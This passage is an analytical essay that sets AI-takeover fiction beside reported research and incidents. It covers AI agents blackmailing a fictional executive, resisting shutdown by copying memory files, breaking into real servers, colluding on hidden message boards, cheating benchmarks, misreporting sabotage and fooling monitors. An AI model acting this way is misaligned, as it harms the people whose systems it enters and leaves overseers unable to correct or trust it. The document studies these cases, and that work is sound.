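Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, is close to Good's argument. Prime Intellect is a supercomputer that has to obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. While studying its own processors, it discovers that the physical effect they depend on can rearrange matter at a distance. The First Law forbids it to let people die, so it starts curing them. This takes more computing power, which it can now get by making as many processors as it likes. It soon rebuilds the universe as a kind of simulation in which nobody can die or come to harm against their will.

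Williams avoids the problem of diminishing returns by giving Prime Intellect a loophole in physics. The machine is about as docile as Good could have asked, but its inventor, Lawrence, still can't stop it, because the First Law ranks above his orders. The people it has saved are immortal and bored, and some spend their time arranging elaborate deaths that never last. After centuries, Lawrence and a woman named Caroline convince it that saving everyone has harmed them, and it breaks down, another machine defeated by a paradox.

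The best-known example of a harmless goal pursued without limit comes from philosophy. In a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only final goal was to make paperclips. It would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom was not predicting this. He chose paperclips because nobody would think they justified this, and he argued that high intelligence would not lead a machine to the same judgment. Building factories is an instrumental goal for this machine, as adding processors is for Prime Intellect.

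In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player acts as the machine. The player clicks a button to make a paperclip, sells it, and spends the money on wire and equipment. Human owners reward good results with trust, which the player exchanges for processors and memory. Curing cancer and achieving world peace earn more trust. The owners therefore hand over control gradually, and they have none left by the time the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones.

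The player then takes the Earth apart and sends out probes that copy themselves. Each probe has a limited number of design points, which the player divides among speed, copying, protection from hazards and other traits. Some copies drift away from the goal of making paperclips and become enemies, a process something like mutation. The game ends at 30 septendecillion (3 × 10⁵⁵) paperclips, when the universe has no matter left. Reaching that total from a single paperclip takes only about 184 doublings. Watching the numbers rise is so satisfying that a player can easily forget there were ever any people, which makes the game a better argument for Bostrom's point than most essays on it.

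### Growth without intelligence

| Work | What drives growth | What it consumes | Variation and selection | What halts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Second Variety" | Orders to kill people | Not stated | Factories redesign the claws | Possibly their own rivalry |
| "Autofac" | Orders to supply people | Minerals | Factories fight; inheritance is unclear | Nothing |
| "Crabs on the Island" | A copying routine | Metal, sunlight | Yes, by design | Lack of metal |
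| Berserker stories | Orders to destroy life | Minerals | Random tactics only | Human fleets |
| *The Invincible* | Competition to last longest | Metal, sunlight | Yes, over millions of years | Probably sunlight |
| *The Shockwave Rider* | Its author's purpose | Network capacity | No | A limit its author set |
| *Prime Intellect* | A duty to protect people | All matter | No | Its own breakdown |
| *Universal Paperclips* | A goal of making paperclips | All matter | Some probes drift | Lack of matter |

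Only the machines in the last two rows have to become more intelligent to grow. Growth in the logistic equation depends on a rate of copying and a limit, and a machine can copy itself quickly without knowing that it is doing so. The factories' representative in "Autofac" says it is "not capable of conceptual thought", but it wins an argument with the cleverest man in the story by repeating the conditions on its tapes. In the first Berserker story, a pilot whose mind is under attack gets his pet to play a board game for him. The animal matches each position to a diagram and makes the move marked there, which convinces the Berserker that the pilot can still think.

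It is less clear whether blind copying could produce anything as capable as the machines in these stories. *From Idea to Reality* describes the experiments of Nils Aall Barricelli, who began by drawing rows of numbers on graph paper. Each number copied itself a few squares to the left or right, and when two landed on the same square, a different number replaced them. The numbers adapted, but Barricelli complained that they would never be more than numbers. He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with help from a particular neighbour, and in 1953 he ran this version at night on a computer in Princeton. Groups of numbers appeared that reproduced together, repaired damage and suffered from parasites. In 1960 he made the groups compete at a simple board game. They improved in several runs, but the results were inconsistent, and in at least one run a parasite stopped its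 host from improving further.

Selection among mindless copies can produce organisation that nobody designed, but it is slow and unreliable. Barricelli's populations ran for thousands of generations. Dneprov's crabs have about 20 generations before the ship returns, far too few for the changes he describes unless their copying is very inaccurate. Lem's millions of years are more reasonable. Dick has his factories design the new claws, which is quicker, but something in the factories must then understand people well enough to predict that soldiers will open the door to a child.

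People also have fewer ways to deal with a machine that has no intentions. Colossus makes threats, but it also makes agreements and keeps most of them, and Prime Intellect will at least listen to an argument. The crew in *The Invincible* can't offer the flies anything or frighten them. By the end, Rohan, an officer who has walked among them to look for missing men, thinks people should leave the planet alone.

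## How the plots compare with what real AI systems have done

Real AI systems have now done some version of most steps in the plot, although on a far smaller scale than Colossus and often during a test. In a staged test, researchers invent the company, the emails and the people, so nobody outside the experiment can be harmed. A real event affects outside people or computers, even if it starts during a test, as several of the most serious events of 2026 did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. That is sensible for counting incidents, but the best evidence on blackmail comes from such a test.

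### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

In 2025 Anthropic ran the experiment that comes closest to *Colossus*. Its researchers gave a language model the role of Alex, an agent that reads all the email at Summit Bridge, a fictional company, and can send messages without approval. They instructed it to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, would wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day and install a system aligned with this outlook. They also showed that Johnson, who was married, was having an affair.

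The researchers then removed the honest alternatives. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and anyone likely to succeed Johnson agreed with him. The model therefore had to choose between failing and causing harm. The researchers ran this scenario 100 times on each of sixteen models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent, but its GPT-4o in only 15 per cent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12 per cent of runs after a small change to it. Anthropic named this behaviour agentic misalignment, meaning that an AI agent chooses by itself to act harmfully in order to pursue a goal or avoid being replaced.

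Variations on the test suggest some reasons for the blackmail. With no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone. When Alex had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 per cent to about zero, but Opus 4's fell only to 86 per cent. The argument from instrumental goals does not predict Opus 4's result, since the replacement would have carried on the same work. Some models wrote reasoning that cast doubt on the emails' description of the replacement, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical without giving a reason. In another version, Alex faced no threat of replacement but the company had changed direction, and all sixteen models leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival at least occasionally.

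Direct prohibitions, including one on using personal affairs as leverage, cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. This is like raising *W*, the archive machine's reluctance to defy its staff, but not by enough to stop the blackmail entirely. In an even more contrived version, Johnson is trapped in a server room in lethal conditions. Seven of the ten models in the results cancelled the emergency alert in more than half of their runs.

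Anthropic concedes that real work usually offers more options, and that putting the affair so close to the shutdown may have made blackmail the obvious next step in the story, regardless of what the models had learned from fiction. The models may also have known it was a test. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it wrote that it was, and in 55.1 per cent of those where it wrote that the situation was real. So it was probably not just playing along, though what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour. The study counted threats but could not show whether they would work, because the people at Summit Bridge were fictional.

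Newer Claude models do much better on the blackmail test, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). Part of the improvement may come from the models recognising the test. When researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

The new staged failures in this follow-up resemble workplace disputes more than the plot of *Colossus*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to an experiment on another model. After the project lead overruled it, it disabled the experiment, reported a successful run, and admitted this only when asked directly. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them, while ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly. In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional Anthropic,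 where the company was misreporting a safety result. When the company blocked its outgoing email, the model coached a frightened junior researcher to raise the matter with outsiders. HARLIE works through Auberson in much the same way, though Opus 4.5 also warned the researcher about the risk to her job.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a real case of coercion, the MJ Rathbun incident. An autonomous AI agent submitted a contribution to matplotlib, a programming library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack was far less serious than the fictional destruction of a Siberian town, but it was not staged.

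### Real break-ins

In *WarGames*, WOPR treats a game as if it were a war. Some Claude models have made roughly the opposite mistake, describing the real internet as a simulation while they attacked real organisations on it. Anthropic assessed four break-ins by its models in September 2026. In each case, the model was doing a hacking exercise built by an outside company. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

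Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 understood that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, since it usually carried on attacking when researchers reran the episode.

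Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July, when the company regarded them as closer to operational failures. By September it no longer took the models' explanations at face value. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no attempt to hide anything. It also found no goals beyond the exercise, but that doesn't distinguish the models from WOPR, which has none either.

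The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single exercise. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

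*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The agent had repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical.

The best-documented case is the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where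 nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The Australian government did not know about the breach for nearly twelve weeks, unlike the officers at NORAD in *WarGames*, whose screens fill with missiles at once.

### Agents that found each other

The link between Colossus and Guardian also has a real counterpart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that the company meant to keep apart during training began leaving notes for each other in an internal software library. The first note, on 12 May, asked other agents for a missing file. By early July the agents were using the library so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the notes as a side effect, but the agents had a new message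 board by 8 July. They found this other route without threatening anyone, whereas Colossus has to fire a missile to get its line back.

They then used the board to share discoveries and divide up the work on a security test called ExploitGym, and they looked for answers in places they had no permission to enter. Within days they had broken into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs. An internal team had noticed the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with the July crash did not understand its importance. Auberson and Handley miss a similar chance with HARLIE.

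The agents' motive was mundane by the standards of fiction. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the board. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. But some had read that the published test also checks how a model reaches its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the whole intrusion earned them no extra points.

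The agents also did not agree with each other as readily as Colossus and Guardian do. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as permission. Several refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI agents had done something similar on the public internet earlier in the year. Investigators found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode only in September, after a news report (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

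### Money, computing power and copies

Real agents have also tried to acquire resources, usually for a narrow purpose. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, which required a phone number. It tried to pay for a number with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, but failed at both and found a free email service instead. In a case from Forlini's October article, an OpenAI model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It wrote that anyone could have stolen the funds, so their owner had effectively abandoned them.

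The agents in the Hugging Face incident went further. They worked together to pool the computing power of test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, a little as P-1 does with its stolen mainframes. OpenAI also found that some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is probably the best real evidence so far for the argument from instrumental goals. The agents went beyond Omohundro's chess robot because they gathered resources before they had a particular use for them.

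There is much less evidence of self-copying. In one staged scenario, Lynch and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to accept shutdown gracefully. When the shutdown order came, it copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make further copies. When told to take the files down, it removed the visible request for copies and secretly saved the files elsewhere. The files contained only notes, which in von Neumann's terms are part of the tape and none of the machinery. The model's weights, the huge set of numbers that make up the model itself, stayed on Google's computers. OpenAI's account of the July incident describes stolen credentials, private data and control of servers, but no agent taking its own weights.

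### What the stories miss

Colossus is a single computer in a mountain, and Forbin knows where it is even though he can't get in. A commercial model runs as many separate copies at once, each with its own task. The Hugging Face incident involved multiple agents, so there was no single machine to argue with, as Kirk argues with Nomad, and no single memory bank to remove. Most of the agents were copies of one unreleased model, yet they got in each other's way. One complained on the board that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause.

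But the copies all depended on OpenAI's chips and electricity. They could run programs on other people's servers, but the model directing those programs ran only on OpenAI's. OpenAI could therefore stop the test runs and quarantine the weights. Fiction writers understood that a machine would need people to build and repair things, but they paid less attention to the possibility that it could break into other computers and still be unable to run its own model on them. An agent that copied its weights would still need somebody else's specialised chips to run them.

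Fictional machines also tend to announce what they want, as in "This is the voice of world control". Real systems have done nothing equivalent, although Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that one of the first cases under OpenAI's new disclosure framework involved an agent removing the "obligation to be subservient". Most of the 2026 incidents resulted from errors and from agents continuing to try when they should have given up. OpenAI's agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, and nobody had trained them well enough to stop. The closest fictional parallel is the factories in Dick's "Autofac", which keep delivering razor blades long after anyone wants them to.

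The companies' incentives played a large part in this. They test models with safeguards off to learn what the models can do at full strength. OpenAI later found that its normal product settings could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym, but it had not used them in the tests. Training may have made things worse. OpenAI found that its own training had reinforced complex cheating in the months before the incident. Forlini's October article quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that does not detect cheating "pays out anyway", so the model learns to cheat again. Gerrold and Hertling also wrote about budgets and server quotas, but their AIs, HARLIE and ELOPe, manipulate companies that would otherwise have behaved sensibly.

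### What they anticipated

The stories were right to emphasize the moment when people hand over authority. Real AI systems gain authority one permission at a time, which is closer to the owners' gradually increasing trust in *Universal Paperclips* than to the President's speech about Colossus. The Australian breach began with an agent that was only supposed to look up medical spending. The companies can still revoke these permissions, so they have not yet fully handed over control.

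Companies also increasingly use AI models to grade other models, and on 6 October one of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Lynch and colleagues tested the problem directly by asking models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time when the instructions said that an accurate label would train such refusals away, and 16.7 per cent of the time when they said that an inaccurate label would do so. Few of the stories have a machine that people trust to judge other machines but whose verdicts depend on what they will be used for.

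Butler and Forster also saw early that switching a machine off can be disruptive even when the switch works. After July, OpenAI paused part of its training on its newest models and moved staff to security work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and the company described the cost and delays as significant. AISI stopped its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). No machine was threatening either organization, and the dependence Butler predicted doesn't require threats. Both organizations have accepted the disruption for now, but they depend on the models far less than the people in Forster's cells depend on the Machine.

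### Do the events vindicate the fiction?

A sceptic can fairly point out that the most dramatic numbers come from tests that researchers adjusted until the models misbehaved. Anthropic refined its blackmail scenario against two of its own models to increase the chance of harmful behaviour. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by their results, because they searched harder for failures in some than in others. Many of the real break-ins happened while models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Nobody permanently lost control of a model. The genre also has so many plots, including machines that hide in a telephone exchange or breed metal crabs, that some were bound to match what real systems did.

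However, the breaches were real and repeated. Models from two rival companies entered systems belonging to businesses and a government, and AISI describes its own incident as one of several across the sector. OpenAI's agents regained internet access after staff had cut it off. The company often took months to discover what its agents had done, which would have been a serious problem if the agents had been trying to stay hidden. The sceptic's point that safeguards were off also supports the comparison with fiction, because many of these stories begin with the safety systems off.

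The second case seems stronger for the early steps of the plot, and the first for the ending. A machine can disobey, find allies and take resources without hating anyone or becoming conscious, as Asimov and Hertling supposed. The incidents offer almost no evidence of anything like Skynet's panic or AM's hatred. They also leave open whether people could stop a more capable system, and the evidence on monitoring is mixed. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in Anthropic's own incidents. But another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage and recklessness, would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

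## How AI researchers use stories and argue against them

Researchers were writing about losing control of AI decades before these incidents, and some credited fiction writers with raising the idea first. In his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction had made the same argument. He added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" (quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*).

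### Advisers, novelists and readers

Stanley Kubrick consulted Good while making *2001*, though accounts differ on when. *In Memoriam* (2009), from Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, says he went to Hollywood in 1967. A post from the university's archives puts the consultation before his move to America that year. This seems more likely because Kubrick shot the film near London and Good was living in England. The archives' post presumes that HAL owed much to Good, but neither account records what he told Kubrick. The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, guesses that his papers on intelligent machines made him the obvious person to ask. According to The Independent, Good mostly thought computers were a marvellous tool at the time and only occasionally suspected that they might become dangerous.

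Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a fuller account in *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, a 2011 interview with Web of Stories. He recalls that Kubrick came to him mainly about computer graphics, toured several laboratories, and decided that animators could do better by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that they would be articulate but probably wouldn't understand much of what they said. Kubrick ignored the second half of this answer and made HAL understand the astronauts well enough to plot against them. He also refused to tell Minsky the story, as Minsky recalls in *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, so Minsky probably had no say in the computer's rebellion.

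Minsky, who advised Kubrick on *2001*, also used fiction to explain the dangers of AI. He says in *Why I prefer science fiction to general literature* that he read little except science and science fiction, and Arthur C. Clarke lived in his house for a while. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1984), Minsky predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step and instead tell computers what they wanted. He thought this was dangerous because a machine free to choose its own methods has more ways to misinterpret a wish, as in "The Monkey's Paw". He thought the greatest risk was a program designed to make itself more powerful, because a small accident in its design could lead it to put its goals ahead of ours.

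Minsky's examples were HAL, the robots of "With Folded Hands", and Colossus, which he describes as saving humanity from an enemy that people don't suspect. That description fits the sequels, with their Martians, better than the first Colossus novel. The slip doesn't weaken his argument, because he has already made it without the stories and uses them only to illustrate it.

Vernor Vinge was both a science-fiction writer and a professor of computer science and mathematics. He published *True Names* in 1981, when the internet had only a couple of hundred host machines, according to the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*. In his 1993 paper on the coming "singularity", written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he suggested that science-fiction writers had felt the problem first. They had to write specific stories about what technology might do, and more and more of them ran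 into "an opaque wall across the future" at the point where machines became cleverer than people.

The paper also argues against two safeguards familiar from fiction: locking the machine up and building in rules like Asimov's. Against the first, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each hour of their time would give the prisoner more than a century to think of helpful advice that would also lead to freedom. Against the second, Vinge expected rules strict enough to be safe to make a machine less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. The second argument is better, because speed alone may not be enough to escape. Vinge himself doubted that a dog could reach any human insight by thinking for a thousand years.

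Later researchers often say that fiction drew them to the subject. For the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) reports that one named Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to be an expert in cognitive robotics. Another said that *Neuromancer* gave his team no research ideas but made them want a cooler interface. Dillon finds that reported cases of an invention coming straight from a story are rare and often turn out to be false. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, not in a story. Minsky did try to build something from Clarke's fiction. He and scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory spent six months trying to design a pulley for a space elevator,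 without success.

Twenty people's memories are weak evidence, and the study included no one who loved the same books but went into another field. Working in AI may also lead people to read science fiction. One British research centre has named communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them.

Fiction may draw people into AI research, but it doesn't seem to settle what they think about the dangers. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of modern neural networks, both trace their interest partly to *2001*. LeCun was fascinated by HAL as a child, according to Liberty Science Center's *Yann LeCun*. Bengio read a lot of Asimov, Bradbury and Clarke, and told Gulf News that the idea of our creations turning against us was "ridiculous", because we were projecting our own psychology into machines. He has since become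 one of the best-known scientists warning about that danger, while LeCun has become one of the best-known sceptics. LeCun nevertheless describes HAL, in the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun* interview, as a case of misaligned values, because it had an objective and no rule against killing people to achieve it.

### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent most of his career arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objects to using films in the argument at all. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply is about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The fallacy is drawing conclusions about the real world from things made up for a story. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, says he named it in a 2003 talk.

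How often fictional computers turn on the people who put them in charge of weapons reflects what authors and audiences like. Colossus, Skynet and AM all do it, but nobody would finance a film about a defence computer that worked reliably until it was retired. These stories therefore can't show how often real defence computers would turn on people, because the stories would be the same whether real ones were deadly or perfectly safe.

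Choosing plots for their entertainment value doesn't always exaggerate the danger. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that humanity dying out suddenly and without warning may be much more probable than a war in which heroes beat the robots, but films almost never show it because it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

Yudkowsky thinks correcting for these biases would not be enough, because a story can't express uncertainty. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft with a weapon that has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar, and a 45 per cent chance of being a black discus from Stonehenge. A real author has to pick one, and then do the same for every other detail. A short name such as "*The Matrix*" then makes this long list of guesses feel like a single idea.

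Yudkowsky measures in bits how much evidence it takes to single out a specific scenario. One bit rules out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. Picking one scenario out of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) therefore takes 100 bits, of which the first 98 narrow the field to four and the last two choose among those. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to find the scenarios worth asking about. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put us in capsules has skipped that step. The 100 bits are only illustrative, but the objection would be much the same with 30.

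Most people treat the films more like history from another planet than like prophecy. Yudkowsky points out that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when Skynet was due to attack, but he admits to having treated fiction as history himself. In an argument about whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vinge novel who has such a link and doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

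The essay's argument about priming is weaker now than when Yudkowsky made it, because psychologists have since failed to repeat many of the more striking priming experiments. Priming is when bringing a subject to mind changes the answer to a later question. Yudkowsky reasons that if a glimpse of one word can strongly shift people's estimates, a two-hour film must do terrible damage. The essay's logical point doesn't depend on those experiments. Yudkowsky also allows that an author's choices may reflect a real forecast and deserve whatever weight that forecast has. Vinge's opinion of brain implants is therefore weak evidence about them, although what happened to Blumenthal is not evidence at all.

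### Resemblance to a film

Writers on AI risk have a practical reason, as well as a logical one, to avoid *The Terminator*, because it gives critics an easy target. Most of these writers expect harm from indifferent machines, not hateful ones like those in the film. Eden found that most people who wrote serious essays on the subject explicitly rejected the idea of a robot uprising, but critics kept attacking film plots, and some even attributed those plots to the writers who had rejected them.

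Films also shape what people argue about. Yudkowsky notes that when a discussion begins with *The Matrix*, people end up arguing about who would win a war between humans and machines. They leave out the variety of minds that someone might build and how far the outcome depends on choices made beforehand. Disowning the films is awkward for researchers, because every denial mentions them again and researchers in the same camp use them to get attention. Eden lists Stephen Hawking and colleagues among the scientists who have used films to explain the singularity.

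Sceptics instead use the resemblance to fiction to suggest that a claim is childish. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) catalogues dozens of arguments against worrying, including one that there is no clear path from current tools to "sci-fi-like horrors". The lack of a clear path is a real objection, and evidence can strengthen or weaken it. When the survey appeared, nobody could point to agents breaking into a company's servers to pass a test. Bengio also argued in his early remark that machines have no egos. This is a good reason to doubt that AM is realistic, but it doesn't apply to the archive's transcribing machine, which needs no ego to resist being switched off. Both arguments would be just as strong without the words "science fiction" or "ridiculous".

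H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895 and about atomic bombs in 1914. Someone in the 1930s who dismissed atomic bombs because they appeared in Wells would have been wrong within about a decade, but time travel, which he also wrote about, still hasn't happened. People could tell which one to expect only by looking at the physics.

When a claim about AI resembles a film plot, the resemblance *R* multiplies the odds that the claim is true by P(*R* | the claim is true) / P(*R* | the claim is false). If film-makers choose plots because they are exciting, a true claim about AI is about as likely to resemble a film as a false one. The ratio is then close to 1, so the resemblance barely changes the odds.

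The likelihood ratio for a claim's resemblance to fiction need not be exactly 1. A careful novelist with good advisers might be right slightly more often than chance. But people repeat claims that sound like films more readily than dull ones, so they may pass them on with less evidence. That is a reason to ask for the evidence. Once someone has produced it, the resemblance gives no further reason to believe or doubt the claim. If a person turns out to believe in killer robots only because of *The Terminator*, their confidence is not evidence for the claim, but the claim is no less likely than it was before they mentioned it.

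### Stories written to persuade

Somewhat surprisingly, Yudkowsky and people with similar views have started writing fiction themselves. They write scenario fiction, which means detailed stories meant to argue that a particular future is possible or likely.

Gwern Branwen's "It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World" (2022) takes its title from Clippy, the talking paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office. Branwen wrote it to "help stretch your imagination", as quoted in the forum post *Clippy²*, and to make the machine learning of 2022 look strange again. The story uses only known kinds of neural network, with more computing power.

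A researcher at a company called MoogleBook trains a system named HQU, keeping the run just small enough to avoid a month's notice and an ethics review. During training, HQU reads an old web page about an AI named Clippy that behaves well until it can safely stop. To predict what Clippy would say next, HQU has to model Clippy's situation, and it notices that this matches its own. HQU isn't sure that it is Clippy, but if Clippy's kind of success would be worth a billion times an ordinary good result, even a one-in-a-million chance of being Clippy is worth a thousand ordinary results. So HQU acts as Clippy would. It spreads to cloud computers across the internet and later takes over drones through the online services that control them.

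Almost every step in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* links to a research paper, and the main criticism concerns these links. On the forum LessWrong, a reader who knew many of the papers still could not work out how HQU, the story's AI, was supposed to be built. The story also links to MuZero, a game-playing program, to support the idea that networks can learn to search through possible moves internally. Another reader objected that MuZero's designers had programmed the search in. A third replied that MuZero's network learns to predict the results of that search, so it might have learned to do some searching itself.

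One commenter called Branwen's story a Gish gallop, the debating trick of making more claims than an opponent has time to refute. A defender answered that a Gish gallop consists of separate arguments, whereas Branwen's links support the steps of a single one. That is a fair description, but it makes a bad link more serious than it would be among separate arguments, because the whole argument fails if any step does.

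*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is more sober. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander. They presented it as their best guess about the next few years and invited people who disagreed to write rival scenarios.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and each generation helps to build the next. Staff discover that one of them, Agent-4, has been working against them, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. In the other, the company, afraid of China, keeps Agent-4 running, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it. The successor gets most of its resources with official permission. Officials come to rely on its good advice and approve special economic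 zones, which it fills with robot factories. It reaches a secret understanding with its Chinese counterpart, much as Colossus does with Guardian, and in 2030 the machine they design together kills humanity with biological weapons.

Critics concentrated on the dates. One version of the underlying forecast assumed that the length of task an AI could handle would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, and infinitely many take only 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. The task length therefore reaches infinity in just over four years, and it makes little difference whether AI starts with tasks of one minute or one hour. A critic who writes as titotal raised this objection in June 2025. The forecasters corrected parts of the model but defended its general shape.

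AI 2027 never firmly predicted the year in its title. Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of such systems was already 2028 at publication and had moved to around 2030 by late 2025. That December, the project released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had. When progress sped up in 2026, the authors moved their estimates earlier again. Changing a forecast as evidence comes in is sensible, but nobody rewrote the story to match, and readers remember the story better than the footnotes.

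Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a fictional AI takeover in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), which argues for an international halt to developing superintelligence. A company called Galvanic leaves its new model, Sable, to work on mathematical problems overnight on an enormous number of chips. Sable spends some of the time planning. It smuggles out a copy of itself, steals money online, rents computing power, and finds people who will work for it, sometimes without knowing what they are working for. Later it releases a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments and to replace the workers who have died, so they hand over more chips and build more robots.

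Yudkowsky and Soares say that events would not really go like this. They compare the problem to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can't predict the moves but can predict that you will lose. The main complaint about the story, which Alexander shared in his review of the book, is that an invented technique makes Sable so capable so quickly. Sceptics dispute, among other things, whether AI will improve in a sudden jump, and a writer can put such a jump in a story without showing that it is likely.

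### Ten steps at 80 per cent

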